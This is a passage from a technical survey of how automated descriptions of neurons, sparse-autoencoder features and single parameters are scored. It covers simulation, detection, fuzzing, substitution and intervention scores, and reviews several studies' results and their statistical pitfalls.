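Correlation passes on a random sample of inputs but fails on OpenAI's mixture of top and random texts. The mixture contains far more active inputs than ordinary text, so correlation there behaves more like recall.

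Detection has the same problem. With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, its score is the balanced accuracy, which fails the Extra Labels test. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and its description fits those texts and an equal number of inactive ones, so the description's precision is 0.5. But a random sample of 100 inactive texts has a 90% chance of containing none that the description fits, and a judge that makes no mistakes then gives the description a perfect score.

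Correcting for the feature's real frequency doesn't solve this. If one of the 100 inactive texts fits the description, the estimated precision falls from 1 to 0.09, so the estimate is either far too high or far too low. Measuring precision requires a different sample. The researcher can search a large corpus for texts that fit the description and check what fraction activate the feature. Choosing texts by the description is legitimate here because precision concerns only texts that fit it, but it would be wrong when measuring the importance weight.

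Another option is to choose harder inactive examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* suggests taking them from texts that activate features with similar directions, because random texts rarely contain the active token in a different context.

### Weighting the inputs by their effect

The effect of a component on each input can also determine how much that input counts in the component's own score. Let eᵢ be the size of the effect of ablating the component on input i. The effect-weighted recall is

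R = Σ eᵢ over inputs that fit the description / Σ eᵢ over all inputs

For the average ResNet-50 neuron, a description that fits the top 10% of images and no others has an effect-weighted recall of 0.31, but it would score 1 if tested on only the top 100 images.

Getting the values of eᵢ requires no extra runs if the researcher saved the effect for each input when measuring the importance weight. Those runs ablate a component at every token of a text, so they give one value per text, which suits detection. Token-level tests need a value for each token, and the products (r − a) · ∂L/∂n from attribution patching can serve as estimates.

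For simulation, the same idea gives a weighted correlation:

r = Σ eᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ eᵢ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ eᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are now averages weighted by eᵢ.

Weighting each input by its effect works for neurons that have some effect on most inputs, but not for sparse features under zero ablation. An input where the feature is inactive has an effect of zero, so it drops out of every sum. A description is therefore not penalized for wrongly fitting such inputs, however many there are. Even IoU becomes recall under this weighting and fails the Extra Labels test.

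The solution is to weight only recall by causal effect. The researcher measures precision (P) on texts that fit the description, counting each text equally, and combines it with recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). A description that is too narrow then loses recall in proportion to the effect it misses, and one that is too broad loses precision.

Effect-weighting also changes which texts are best to test on. A group of active examples that carries 40% of the effect should make up more than a tenth of the test texts. A simple method is to sample active inputs with probability proportional to eᵢ. The unweighted fraction of sampled inputs that fit the description is then an unbiased estimate of the effect-weighted recall.

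### How much scores vary with the procedure

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested whether a feature keeps its score when a researcher makes a different but equally reasonable choice. It used sparse autoencoders for the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 features per experiment. Each experiment changed one thing: the corpus (four options), the random draw of active examples (five), the explainer (two) or the wording of the description (three paraphrases). Gemini Flash was the judge in every experiment.

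The main measure was the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score whatever the choice. An ICC near 0 means that the score depends almost entirely on the choice. By convention, values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Simulation (Pythia, Apertus) | Detection | Fuzzing |
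|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Some of the variation between corpora may be real, because a feature can be specialised for one kind of text. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. The ten highest-scoring features on each corpus overlapped less than expected by chance.

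The study also compared three autoencoder designs. On Pythia, the random draw accounted for 50% of the variance in simulation scores according to the paper's table, or 59% according to its text. The corpus accounted for 60% of the variance in detection scores. The choice of autoencoder accounted for 3% or less, except for detection on Apertus, where it reached 15%. The shares for the five choices add up to about 100%, so they leave out the real differences between features. A difference in scores between two papers may therefore have little to do with their autoencoders.

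Simulation scores can be unreliable. For one feature in Pythia, five draws of examples led to five nearly identical descriptions, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. All five descriptions had a detection score of 0.65.

Mean simulation scores, however, are not stable across draws. On Pythia, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 over the five draws. Independent errors would mostly cancel in an average over some 240 features, so something must have shifted whole draws at once. This shift lowers the ICC, because a change common to all features counts as variance within each feature. The shift can't explain the poor overlap between the top features of different draws, because that overlap depends only on rank.

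The design of the tests also contributed to the variation. Detection used ten active and ten inactive texts per feature. With so few texts, chance alone gives a score of 0.65 a standard error of about 0.07 to 0.11, and the standard deviation across features on the Pile was only 0.09. The paper defines the simulation score over tokens, but its published prompt is written to get one number per text. If the correlations used one number per text, they were computed from very few data points.

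The results are therefore strong evidence against short tests and weaker evidence against activation scores in general. With 100 texts of each kind, the standard error of a detection score falls to about a third of its value in the short tests. The components with the largest importance weights should get the longest tests, repeated over several draws of texts.

### Scores without the description

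A high score may also reflect the test's design rather than the description's content. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature descriptions. The active examples were 17-token passages cut around the feature's strongest activation, so 91.3% had their peak on the ninth token. In the inactive examples, the ninth token was almost never marked.

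A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description. The language model judges averaged 0.838. The inactive examples also had more marks than the active ones, and a rule that only counted marks scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen inferred which version of the code had produced the marks and used it to reconstruct their positions. If the marks in inactive examples were instead in random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and would no longer clearly beat the judges. The counting rule doesn't depend on these positions.

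Other test sets have similar flaws. In the current version of delphi, the open-source library for detection and fuzzing, every inactive fuzzing example has a mark in the same position. By default, the explainer in Chen's setup had already used 10 of the 50 active test examples.

OpenAI's simulation data lists each neuron's five top texts first. Predicting activity at every token of those five texts, and nowhere else, gives an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the texts. But the result shows that a simulator can get a fairly high pooled correlation by distinguishing active texts from inactive ones, without identifying which tokens matter. Chen therefore recommends also reporting the correlation within texts, computed after subtracting each text's mean from both the predictions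 and the real activations.

#### Whether the shortcuts changed any results

The judges may not have used these shortcuts. They rarely followed the ninth-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such cases per judge. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting marks worked better, so they may have used the number of marks.

Chen also tested whether the shortcuts changed the ranking of features. A commercial model called Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred passages and on passages cut at random positions. Its average score was 0.478 on the centred passages and 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. The passages also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive examples, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcuts. Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts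 reordered the features, but with so few features and one judge, the test could have missed a moderate change.

For an importance-weighted score, a correct ranking isn't enough. The weighted mean claims to measure how well people understand a network, so the level of the scores matters. Two controls can show how much of that level comes from the descriptions:

- **Shuffled descriptions.** Give each component another component's description. On the randomly cut passages, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and that of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Both scores therefore did depend on the descriptions.
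- **The best rule that ignores the description.** On the same passages, the best single position for all features scored 0.015.

For fuzzing, Chen proposes drawing the marks in inactive examples from the same distribution as those in active ones. Chen proves that no rule based on the marks alone could then do better than chance on average, but does not build such a test.

### Using a different model as the judge

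OpenAI used GPT-4 both to write descriptions and to simulate activations from them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which also scores descriptions by substituting their predictions into the network, gives two reasons to use different models for the two steps. The explainer might write in a kind of code that only it can interpret. It might also misunderstand a concept, and a simulator with the same misunderstanding would predict the right activations from a wrong description. In both cases, the description would score well but mislead a human reader.

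For example, suppose a model wrongly interprets "biweekly" as always meaning twice a week, and a feature is active on mentions of twice-weekly events. The model describes the feature as "biweekly events" and predicts its activations correctly when it judges that description. A person who takes "biweekly" to mean every two weeks would predict the wrong activations.

Oikarinen and Weng used two different models from the SigLIP family of image–text models. Because these models share a training method, they may also share some mistakes. A judge from another developer is safer, though models trained on much of the same internet text can still make the same errors.

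The available evidence doesn't suggest that judges generally favour their own descriptions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Gemini Flash scored descriptions of Pythia features written by itself and by GPT-4o mini. Its own descriptions averaged 0.740 on simulation and 0.643 on detection, while GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.753 and 0.637. These averages don't rule out shared errors on particular features. Having people rate the descriptions of the few components with the largest importance weights would be an affordable and more direct check.

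### Why importance weights can't repair a bad score

Weighting a score by importance changes how much it counts but doesn't correct it if it is wrong. If the score is recall, the description "any text" gets 1 for every component, because it fits every active input. The weighted mean is then 1 for any weights, including exact causal effects. Similarly, if a rule about the position of marks scores 0.98 on every component, the weighted mean is also 0.98.

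Weighting can make the error larger. In the three-neuron example, suppose the scores are recalls and someone replaces neuron C's poor description with "any text", which is uninformative about C. C's score rises from 0.2 to 1. The plain mean then rises from 0.63 to 0.90, and the weighted mean from 0.26 to 0.98.

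## Scoring a description by putting its predictions into the model

A substitution score measures how much the network's output changes when the predicted activations replace the component's real ones. If the description captures everything about the component that later layers use, the output stays the same. An activation score, by contrast, penalises a wrong prediction equally whether or not the rest of the network uses the activation at that token.

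### The 2023 formula

Bills and colleagues introduced the method under the name "ablation scoring". For one neuron, it works like this:

1. Run the network normally and save its next-token probabilities at every token.
2. Have a simulator predict the neuron's activations from the description, and convert the predictions to the neuron's own scale.
3. Run the network again with these predictions in place of the real activations.
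4. Run it once more with the neuron fixed at its mean activation.
5. Compare the outputs of steps 3 and 4 with the normal output.

Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

score = 1 − E[ AvgJSD( m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x) ) ] / E[ AvgJSD( m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x) ) ]

where m(x) is the network's output on text x, n = s(x) means that the neuron takes its simulated activations, and n = μ means that it takes its mean over all tokens. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over token positions, and E is an average over texts.

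The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions p and q with their midpoint h = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖h) + ½ KL(q‖h)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, unlike the KL divergence, is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. For small changes it is about a quarter of the KL divergence. That factor cancels in the ratio, so either measure gives nearly the same score when the effects are small.

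A score of 1 means substituting the predictions left the output unchanged. A score of 0 means it changed the output as much as substituting the mean did, and a negative score means it changed the output more.

Comparing with the mean ensures that a description gets no credit for the neuron's average level. Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and damage is proportional to the squared error in the activation. Setting the neuron to zero does 2² + 1² = 5 units of damage, while the description "always active", which predicts 2 at every token, does 1 unit. This description gives no information about when the activation rises or falls, and it scores 0 against the mean, but it would score 0.8 against a baseline of zero.

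#### Same correlation, different score

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the word "bank" in a sentence about money, 4 on "bank" in a sentence about rivers, and 0 on six other tokens. One description mentions only money and the other only rivers. Each identifies one of the two active tokens, so the predictions from each description have a correlation of 0.65 with the real activations.

Now suppose that later layers use this neuron only in the sentence about money. After conversion to the neuron's scale, each description predicts 4 at the token it matches and 0.57 everywhere else. The money description is exactly right at the one token that matters, so it scores 1. The rivers description predicts 0.57 there instead of 4, an error of 3.43, while predicting the mean of 1 would give an error of only 3. If damage is proportional to the squared error, the rivers description scores 1 −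 (3.43/3)² = −0.31.

### Calibrating the predictions

Simulators usually predict activations on an arbitrary scale, which doesn't affect correlation but does affect substitution. The judge in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for example, gives numbers from 0 to 10, and an activation of 8 might be far outside a feature's normal range. Before substitution, the researcher has to convert each prediction s into c · s + d, where c and d are constants.

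OpenAI's method calculates c and d directly:

c = ρ · σₐ/σₛ  and  d = μₐ − c · μₛ

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real activations, σₐ and μₐ are the standard deviation and mean of the real activations, and σₛ and μₛ are those of the predictions. This is ordinary least-squares regression. If the predictions have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the real activations have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation is 0.6, then c is 0.15 and d is 0.05. A prediction of 8 becomes an activation of 1.25.

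The factor ρ pulls unreliable predictions towards the mean. Without it, the converted predictions would vary as much as the real activations, and their average squared error would be 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the activations. Always predicting the mean gives an error equal to that variance, so any description with a correlation below 0.5 would do worse than the mean. With the factor, the error is (1 − ρ²) times the variance, which is never more than the error from predicting the mean.

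The conversion can also hide a serious mistake. If a description has the neuron's behaviour backwards, the correlation ρ is negative, so c is negative too, and the conversion reverses the predictions, which corrects their direction. The description can then get a positive score. Setting c to zero whenever ρ is negative prevents this.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng instead used gradient descent to find the c and d that give the highest substitution score. This took 100 backward passes over the calibration data, so they suggest the closed formula for earlier layers, where each pass takes more compute. With either method, the researcher should fit c and d on inputs that are not used for the final score.

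For a sparse feature, a yes-or-no judgement can replace the numerical prediction. The researcher inserts the feature's average nonzero activation wherever the judge answers yes, and zero everywhere else.

### Results on an image classifier

In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng applied substitution scoring to the last block of ResNet-50, using cross-entropy loss instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

score = 1 − Σ |L(with predictions) − L(original)| / Σ |L(with mean) − L(original)|

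They fitted c and d on 10% of the ImageNet validation images and calculated the score on another 20% (10,000 images). Tests of this size had been impractical with language models, but an image–text model can save its representation of each image and reuse it for every description.

Oikarinen and Weng compared three existing methods with two versions of their own. Network Dissection matches a neuron to labelled concepts, MILAN captions the images that activate it most, and CLIP-Dissect matches it to words using an image–text model. Oikarinen and Weng's "linear explanations" describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The simulator estimates the probability that each concept is in an image and adds up the weighted probabilities. One version of the method takes its concepts from the dataset's labels, and the other uses a SigLIP model.

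| Method | Average correlation | Substitution score, closed formula | Substitution score, fitted c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Linear, labels | 0.292 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| Linear, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.060 | 0.073 |

Fitting raised the scores by 15–49% but left the order unchanged. Even the best method removed only about 7% of the damage that mean ablation does. Oikarinen and Weng note that OpenAI's results for language models were similar, with most descriptions scoring close to 0 on random text.

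They give three possible reasons for the low scores: the neurons may have no simple description, the descriptions may be poor, or the simulator may be inaccurate. They believe the neurons themselves are a large part of the problem. The simulator also affects the scores. When they replaced it with an older model from a different family, the average correlation for their best method fell from 0.377 to 0.296.

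### When correlation can stand in for substitution

Like exact ablation, substitution requires a separate run of the network for each component and text, in addition to the simulation. The mean-ablation baseline requires the same number of additional runs, unless the researcher has already measured it for the importance weights.

Because putting predictions into the model takes more compute, Bills and colleagues mostly reported correlations between predicted and actual activations, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Correlation is still common, and *Beyond Top Activations* uses it to evaluate descriptions with human raters.

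Oikarinen and Weng plotted the two scores against each other and found a clear quadratic relationship across all five methods. The calibration explains this relationship, because it makes the squared error equal to (1 − ρ²) times the variance of the activations. If damage is proportional to the squared error, as it roughly is for small changes measured by a divergence, the substitution score is ρ².

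Their score uses absolute changes in loss, which grow in proportion to the error. If the errors have the same shape before and after, the ratio of damages is √(1 − ρ²), and the score is 1 − √(1 − ρ²), or about half of ρ² when ρ is small. For the two linear methods, this formula predicts 0.044 and 0.074, close to the fitted scores of 0.043 and 0.073. For the other three methods, its predictions are lower than the measured scores. Some of that gap arises because correlations vary between neurons, which makes the average of ρ² higher than the square of the average ρ.

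The close match comes partly from the choice of layer. After the last block of ResNet-50, the network only averages each neuron's activations over the image and passes the result to a final linear layer, so an activation is unlikely to matter on some images and be ignored on others, as in the "bank" example. In the middle of a language model, later layers can ignore an activation on some inputs, so the relationship may be much weaker there.

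If this relation between correlation and substitution score holds, correlation can rank methods of writing descriptions, and it ranked all five in the table correctly. But it overstates how much of a neuron's effect a description captures. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a substitution score of about 0.25 when the effect is measured as a divergence, and about 0.13 when it is measured as the absolute change in loss. If the scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 in the three-neuron example are correlations, squaring them lowers the weighted mean from 0.26 to 0.10.

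Squaring the correlation also magnifies the effect of the simulator's faults. The fall in correlation from 0.377 to 0.296 would reduce a substitution score by nearly 40%, even though the neurons and their descriptions stayed the same.

Researchers can also use gradients to estimate the damage, which takes less compute than exact substitution and still accounts for where the network uses the component. The second-order formula for KL divergence applies here too, with the prediction as the replacement value r. Once researchers have the predictions, they can use the same gradients for every component instead of doing a separate run for each. This method shares the weaknesses of other gradient methods, such as missing saturated attention, so researchers need to check its estimates against exact substitution on a sample of components.

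### Describing single parameters with programs

A description in ordinary words needs a simulator to turn it into predictions, so the score depends partly on how good the simulator is. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this by writing each description as a Python function, which always gives the same output for the same input. The components they describe are single parameters in MLP blocks, each setting the strength of one connection.

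They tested four small language models:

- a model of Python code from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), with about 99% of its parameters forced to zero;
- a model of simple English stories with about 98% of its parameters forced to zero;
- a dense model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories;
- Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text.

The code model's training data isn't public, so they used another collection of Python code. The model's loss was 2.34 on the Python code, 3.70 on the English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, which suggests that this collection is fairly similar to the training data.

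#### From a parameter to a program

For each sampled nonzero parameter, the pipeline runs the model with and without the parameter and records the KL divergence at every token. It keeps the tokens that account for the top 90% of the total divergence. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash by default, then receives these tokens with eight tokens of context on each side. It writes a one-line summary and a function that takes a text and a position and returns true or false. The pipeline collects 100 candidate functions this way.

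It scores each candidate function f by conditional ablation. Recovery, as before, is the share of the parameter's effect that returns when the parameter is present only where f returns true. The inverse is the share that returns when the parameter is present only where f returns false. The score combines the two:

score = min( recovery, 1 − inverse )

A good function should have a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A function that always returns true also has these values, so a coverage limit requires f to return true on at least one token and no more than half of the tokens. A function that meets this limit and scores at least 0.75 counts as interpreting the parameter.

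These rules exclude random guesses. A function that returns true at a random 30% of tokens recovers about 30% of the effect, and its inverse recovers the other 70%, so the function scores about 0.3. Because coverage is limited to half, random functions should score at most 0.5.

These measures don't exclude functions that are too broad. Suppose a parameter has an effect at 1% of tokens, and a function returns true at all of these and at another 40% of tokens. The recovery is 1, the inverse is 0, and the coverage is 41%, so the function gets a perfect score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim intended the inverse to catch broad functions, but the effects at tokens where the function returns true and at tokens where it returns false nearly add up to the total. The inverse is therefore usually close to 1 minus the recovery and adds little information. In two of their examples, the recovery and inverse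 are 79% and 19% in one, and 96% and 10% in the other. In practice, the score is a form of effect-weighted recall, and it would be useful to add a separate measure of precision.

#### What the programs can express

Most of the functions check whether the current token is in a short list, and few use tokens more than two or three positions away. That isn't enough to describe some parameters. One parameter in the code model stops it from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. The current token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string, and the best function limited to that token scored −0.98. With access to the eight preceding tokens, the best function scored 0.83.

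The pass rates therefore depend on the language the descriptions are written in. Python functions can't easily express whether a phrase refers to a person, for example, so a parameter with that role would fail even if a sentence could describe it. For this reason, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their rates a lower bound. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

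Descriptions of single parameters can add detail to the description of a neuron. One neuron in the code model is active on numbers and has nine nonzero input parameters. The pipeline found separate functions for several of these parameters, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that appears to detect speech verbs also has input parameters that lower its activation on "thought" and "believed".

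These descriptions specify the tokens where a parameter matters, but not what it does there. For example, "The token is *import* or *from*" doesn't specify which next tokens the parameter makes more likely.

#### Testing on fresh text

Choosing the best of 100 functions risks overfitting, because one of them may fit the sample of text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore divided their text into 12 separate slices. They wrote and selected the functions on the first slice, tested them once on another, and scored them again on the remaining ten. A parameter counted as robustly interpretable if its average score over these ten slices was at least 0.75 and reliably above a baseline for parameters that aren't interpretable.

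| Model | Same text | One fresh slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 37.3 ± 3.9% | 35.3 ± 3.9% | 15.0 ± 1.7% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 ± 1.5% | 17.2 ± 1.4% | 9.6 ± 1.1% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 ± 1.4% | 9.0 ± 1.2% | 1.5 ± 0.6% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 ± 0.9% | 5.0 ± 0.6% | 0.4 ± 0.3% |

The percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero parameters, given with standard errors. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns.

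The code model's pass rate was about three times Pythia's on the text used to write the descriptions, and nearly 40 times Pythia's under the robust test. Most of the dense models' passes disappeared on fresh text, so scoring descriptions only on the original text would have greatly understated the difference.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also estimated that, with a new sample of text, 85–90% of the variation in scores between parameters would persist for the sparse models and 47% for Pythia. The code model's fall from 35.3% to 15.0% is therefore somewhat surprising, because scores that stable shouldn't often change from pass to fail. If the standard errors are binomial, the first two figures for this model come from about 150 parameters and the third from about 440, so some of the fall may come from testing different parameters.

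#### Results by size of effect

The pass rates varied with the size of a parameter's effect. In the sparse models, parameters that changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats were the most likely to be robustly interpretable, and about a quarter of them passed. The Pythia sample had no parameters in this range. The dense story model had few, and their descriptions performed poorly on fresh text.

Effects below 0.000001 nats were too small to measure reliably. The sparse story model's speech-verb neuron has 86 nonzero input parameters, and 66 of them had effects below this threshold. Pass rates can't show whether weak parameters have complicated roles or merely give the language model too little evidence.

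### When the denominator is close to zero

Recovery and OpenAI's score both divide by the component's own effect. An error too small to matter for a strong component can completely change the score of a weak one. The table shows how much the recovery changes if the loss measured with partial restoration is wrong by 0.000001 nats:

| Effect of removing the parameter (nats) | Change in recovery |
|---|---|
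| 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 1 |

When the true effect is zero, the score is one random number divided by another. Suppose the measured effect at each token is independent noise, and a function returns true at a random half of the tokens. Its recovery is then the summed noise at those tokens divided by the summed noise at all tokens. This ratio has a median of 0.5, as expected for a random function, but it reaches 0.75 about 35% of the time. For a function that returns true at 10% of tokens, the chance of reaching 0.75 is 14%. With 100 candidates, at least one would very likely pass.

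Averaging over slices doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio has a Cauchy distribution. Extreme values are so common in this distribution that the average of ten independent draws is as unstable as a single draw. The robust test still rejects most such parameters, because their scores vary widely between slices and so have a large standard error. If a parameter has a small but real effect, adding up the loss changes over all ten slices before dividing gives a better estimate, because the denominator becomes more accurate.

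A small denominator can also come from cancellation. Suppose a parameter lowers the total loss by 3 units at some tokens and raises it by 2 at others, so removing it everywhere adds only 1 unit. A function that picks out exactly the helpful tokens has a recovery of 3, and one that picks out the harmful tokens has a recovery of −2. In the sparse story model, the function for one parameter, "the token is *as*", had a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat recoveries above 1 as numerically unreliable when the effect is very small, but they interpret negative inverses as evidence of a real, localised effect. Either interpretation can be right, and the size of the effect relative to its error helps to show which one applies.

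A score based on divergence avoids this cancellation and can't exceed 1, but it can be extremely negative. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000, and the test text has 1,000 tokens, none of them active. Replacing the feature with its mean changes each activation by 0.0001. If the converted prediction is 0.5 at a single token and 0 elsewhere, its total squared error is 25,000 times that of the mean. If the damage is proportional to squared error, the score is about −25,000. The test text therefore needs to include enough tokens on which the component is active, and the researcher has to weight them by their real frequency if the score should describe ordinary text.

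The simplest protection is to set a minimum effect before looking at the scores, for example five times the standard error of the measured effect, and to give no substitution score to components below it. Many small effects can add up to a large share of the total, so the researcher should also report how many components this rule excludes and their share of the total effect.

### Importance cancels out

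A substitution score is a fraction of the component's own effect, so even a perfectly accurate score can't show how important the component is. Multiplying the score by its denominator, the component's mean-ablation effect, gives the damage the description prevented. The importance weight should therefore be that same effect, measured on the same inputs with the same output measure. If the weight comes from zero ablation instead, the product no longer measures the damage prevented. Replacing many components at once, as EleutherAI did with the features of one layer in Gemma 2 9B, measures their combined damage directly.

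A pass rate also leaves out importance, because it counts every parameter equally. The code model's 15.0% is the share of its sampled nonzero parameters that passed, and these could account for a much larger or smaller share of the sample's total effect. The effects span four orders of magnitude, so the parameters with effects above 0.0001 nats probably account for most of the total. If so, weighting by effect would move the pass rates for both sparse models towards that group's rate of about a quarter, unless the few strongest parameters differ from the rest of the group.

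## Scoring descriptions of what a component does to the output

A description can be accurate about when a component is active without indicating what the component does to the output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on the word "progress" and related forms. Amplifying the feature makes the model favour British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The description "the word *progress*" could get a perfect activation score, even though it would give readers no reason to expect British English. If ablating the feature changed the output a lot, that score would also count heavily in a weighted mean.

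An input description covers what activates a component. Whether it is enough depends on the claim being made. It can be enough for a perfect substitution score, because the network itself turns each predicted activation into an effect. But a person trying to predict the effect of amplifying or removing the component needs an output description, which covers what the component makes the model more or less likely to produce.

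### The 2023 audit of OpenAI's descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues drew this distinction in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, soon after OpenAI published its neuron descriptions. They tested the descriptions in an observational mode and an intervention mode.

The observational mode in "Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" (Huang et al., 2023) tests whether a neuron is active on everything that fits its description and on nothing else. Huang et al. sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. The average precision was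 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 0.56. F1 correlated at −0.1 with OpenAI's score, although a correlation is hard to detect when all the scores are between 0.8 and 1.

The neuron described as "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it was inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron was described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" but was about as active on words such as "major" and "drastic".

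In the intervention mode, they tested whether the network uses a neuron to carry the concept in its description. This requires a task whose answer depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". The test, called an interchange intervention, has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and save the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is" with the saved activation in place of the neuron's own.
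3. Count a success if the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

Huang and colleagues mostly applied this to groups of neurons. They chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that cover 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. They built two tasks for each concept, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by the scores of the matching descriptions and replaced the top K% together. For comparison, they replaced random neurons and, separately, the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test prompts.

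On most tasks, neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as random ones. Neurons with descriptions about numbers did better than random ones but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by activation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. No single neuron changed the model's answer in the intended way on any task.

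This was a demanding test. A neuron that is active on years may have the same activation for 2000 and 2023, so swapping one activation for the other changes nothing, even if the description is accurate and the neuron matters. The test also counts only complete changes of answer, so it would miss a neuron whose ablation adds 0.03 nats of loss. The results therefore show that the descriptions would have been little help in choosing which neurons to edit to change how GPT-2 XL handles a concept, but they don't show that the neurons had no effects.

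### Describing a feature by its outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote descriptions from a feature's effects instead of from the texts that activate it. They used two methods:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction, after normalisation, by the matrix that the model uses to compute its logits. The result gives every token a number, and the explainer receives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
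- **TokenChange** amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but it covers only the feature's direct effect on the logits. TokenChange also includes the feature's indirect effects through later layers.

One test of a description used three sets of generated text, one with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. GPT-4o mini had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For features of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its result), it picked the right set 49.2% of the time using ordinary input descriptions, which are written from activating texts. It was right 56.5% of the time with VocabProj output descriptions and 54.9% with TokenChange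 output descriptions. Input descriptions therefore carry some information about the output, but less than output descriptions do.

The order reversed when the test was about inputs. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five that shouldn't, and a description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the ordinary descriptions passed, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. In Gemma 2, descriptions written from both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests.

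In one of their examples, a feature is active on text about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. The combination helps because the two facts together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

The same distinction matters for steering, which means amplifying a feature to control what a model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared the tokens that each feature's direction most favours with the feature's activations and with its effect on generated text. Features whose tokens matched their effect were much better for steering than features whose tokens matched only their activations, even when the latter seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing features only by activation statistics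 gave worse results than necessary across several tasks and steering methods.

### Intervention scoring

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, introduced a score for output descriptions. It measures how much less surprising a judge finds the description after reading text that the model generated under an intervention:

S = E[ log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | normal text) ]

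Here z is the description, p is the probability that the judge gives it, and E is an average over prompts. If the judge gives the description "reputation" a probability of 0.1% after normal text and 2% after text generated with the feature amplified, the score is log 20, or 3.0 nats. A description that fits any text scores about zero, because its probability is about the same in both cases.

The procedure has four steps:

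1. Collect 40 passages that activate the feature, covering its whole range of activations, and cut each one off after the first active token. Ten are for writing the description and 30 are for scoring it.
2. Amplify the feature on the ten passages and show an explainer which next tokens became more likely. The explainer writes a short description.
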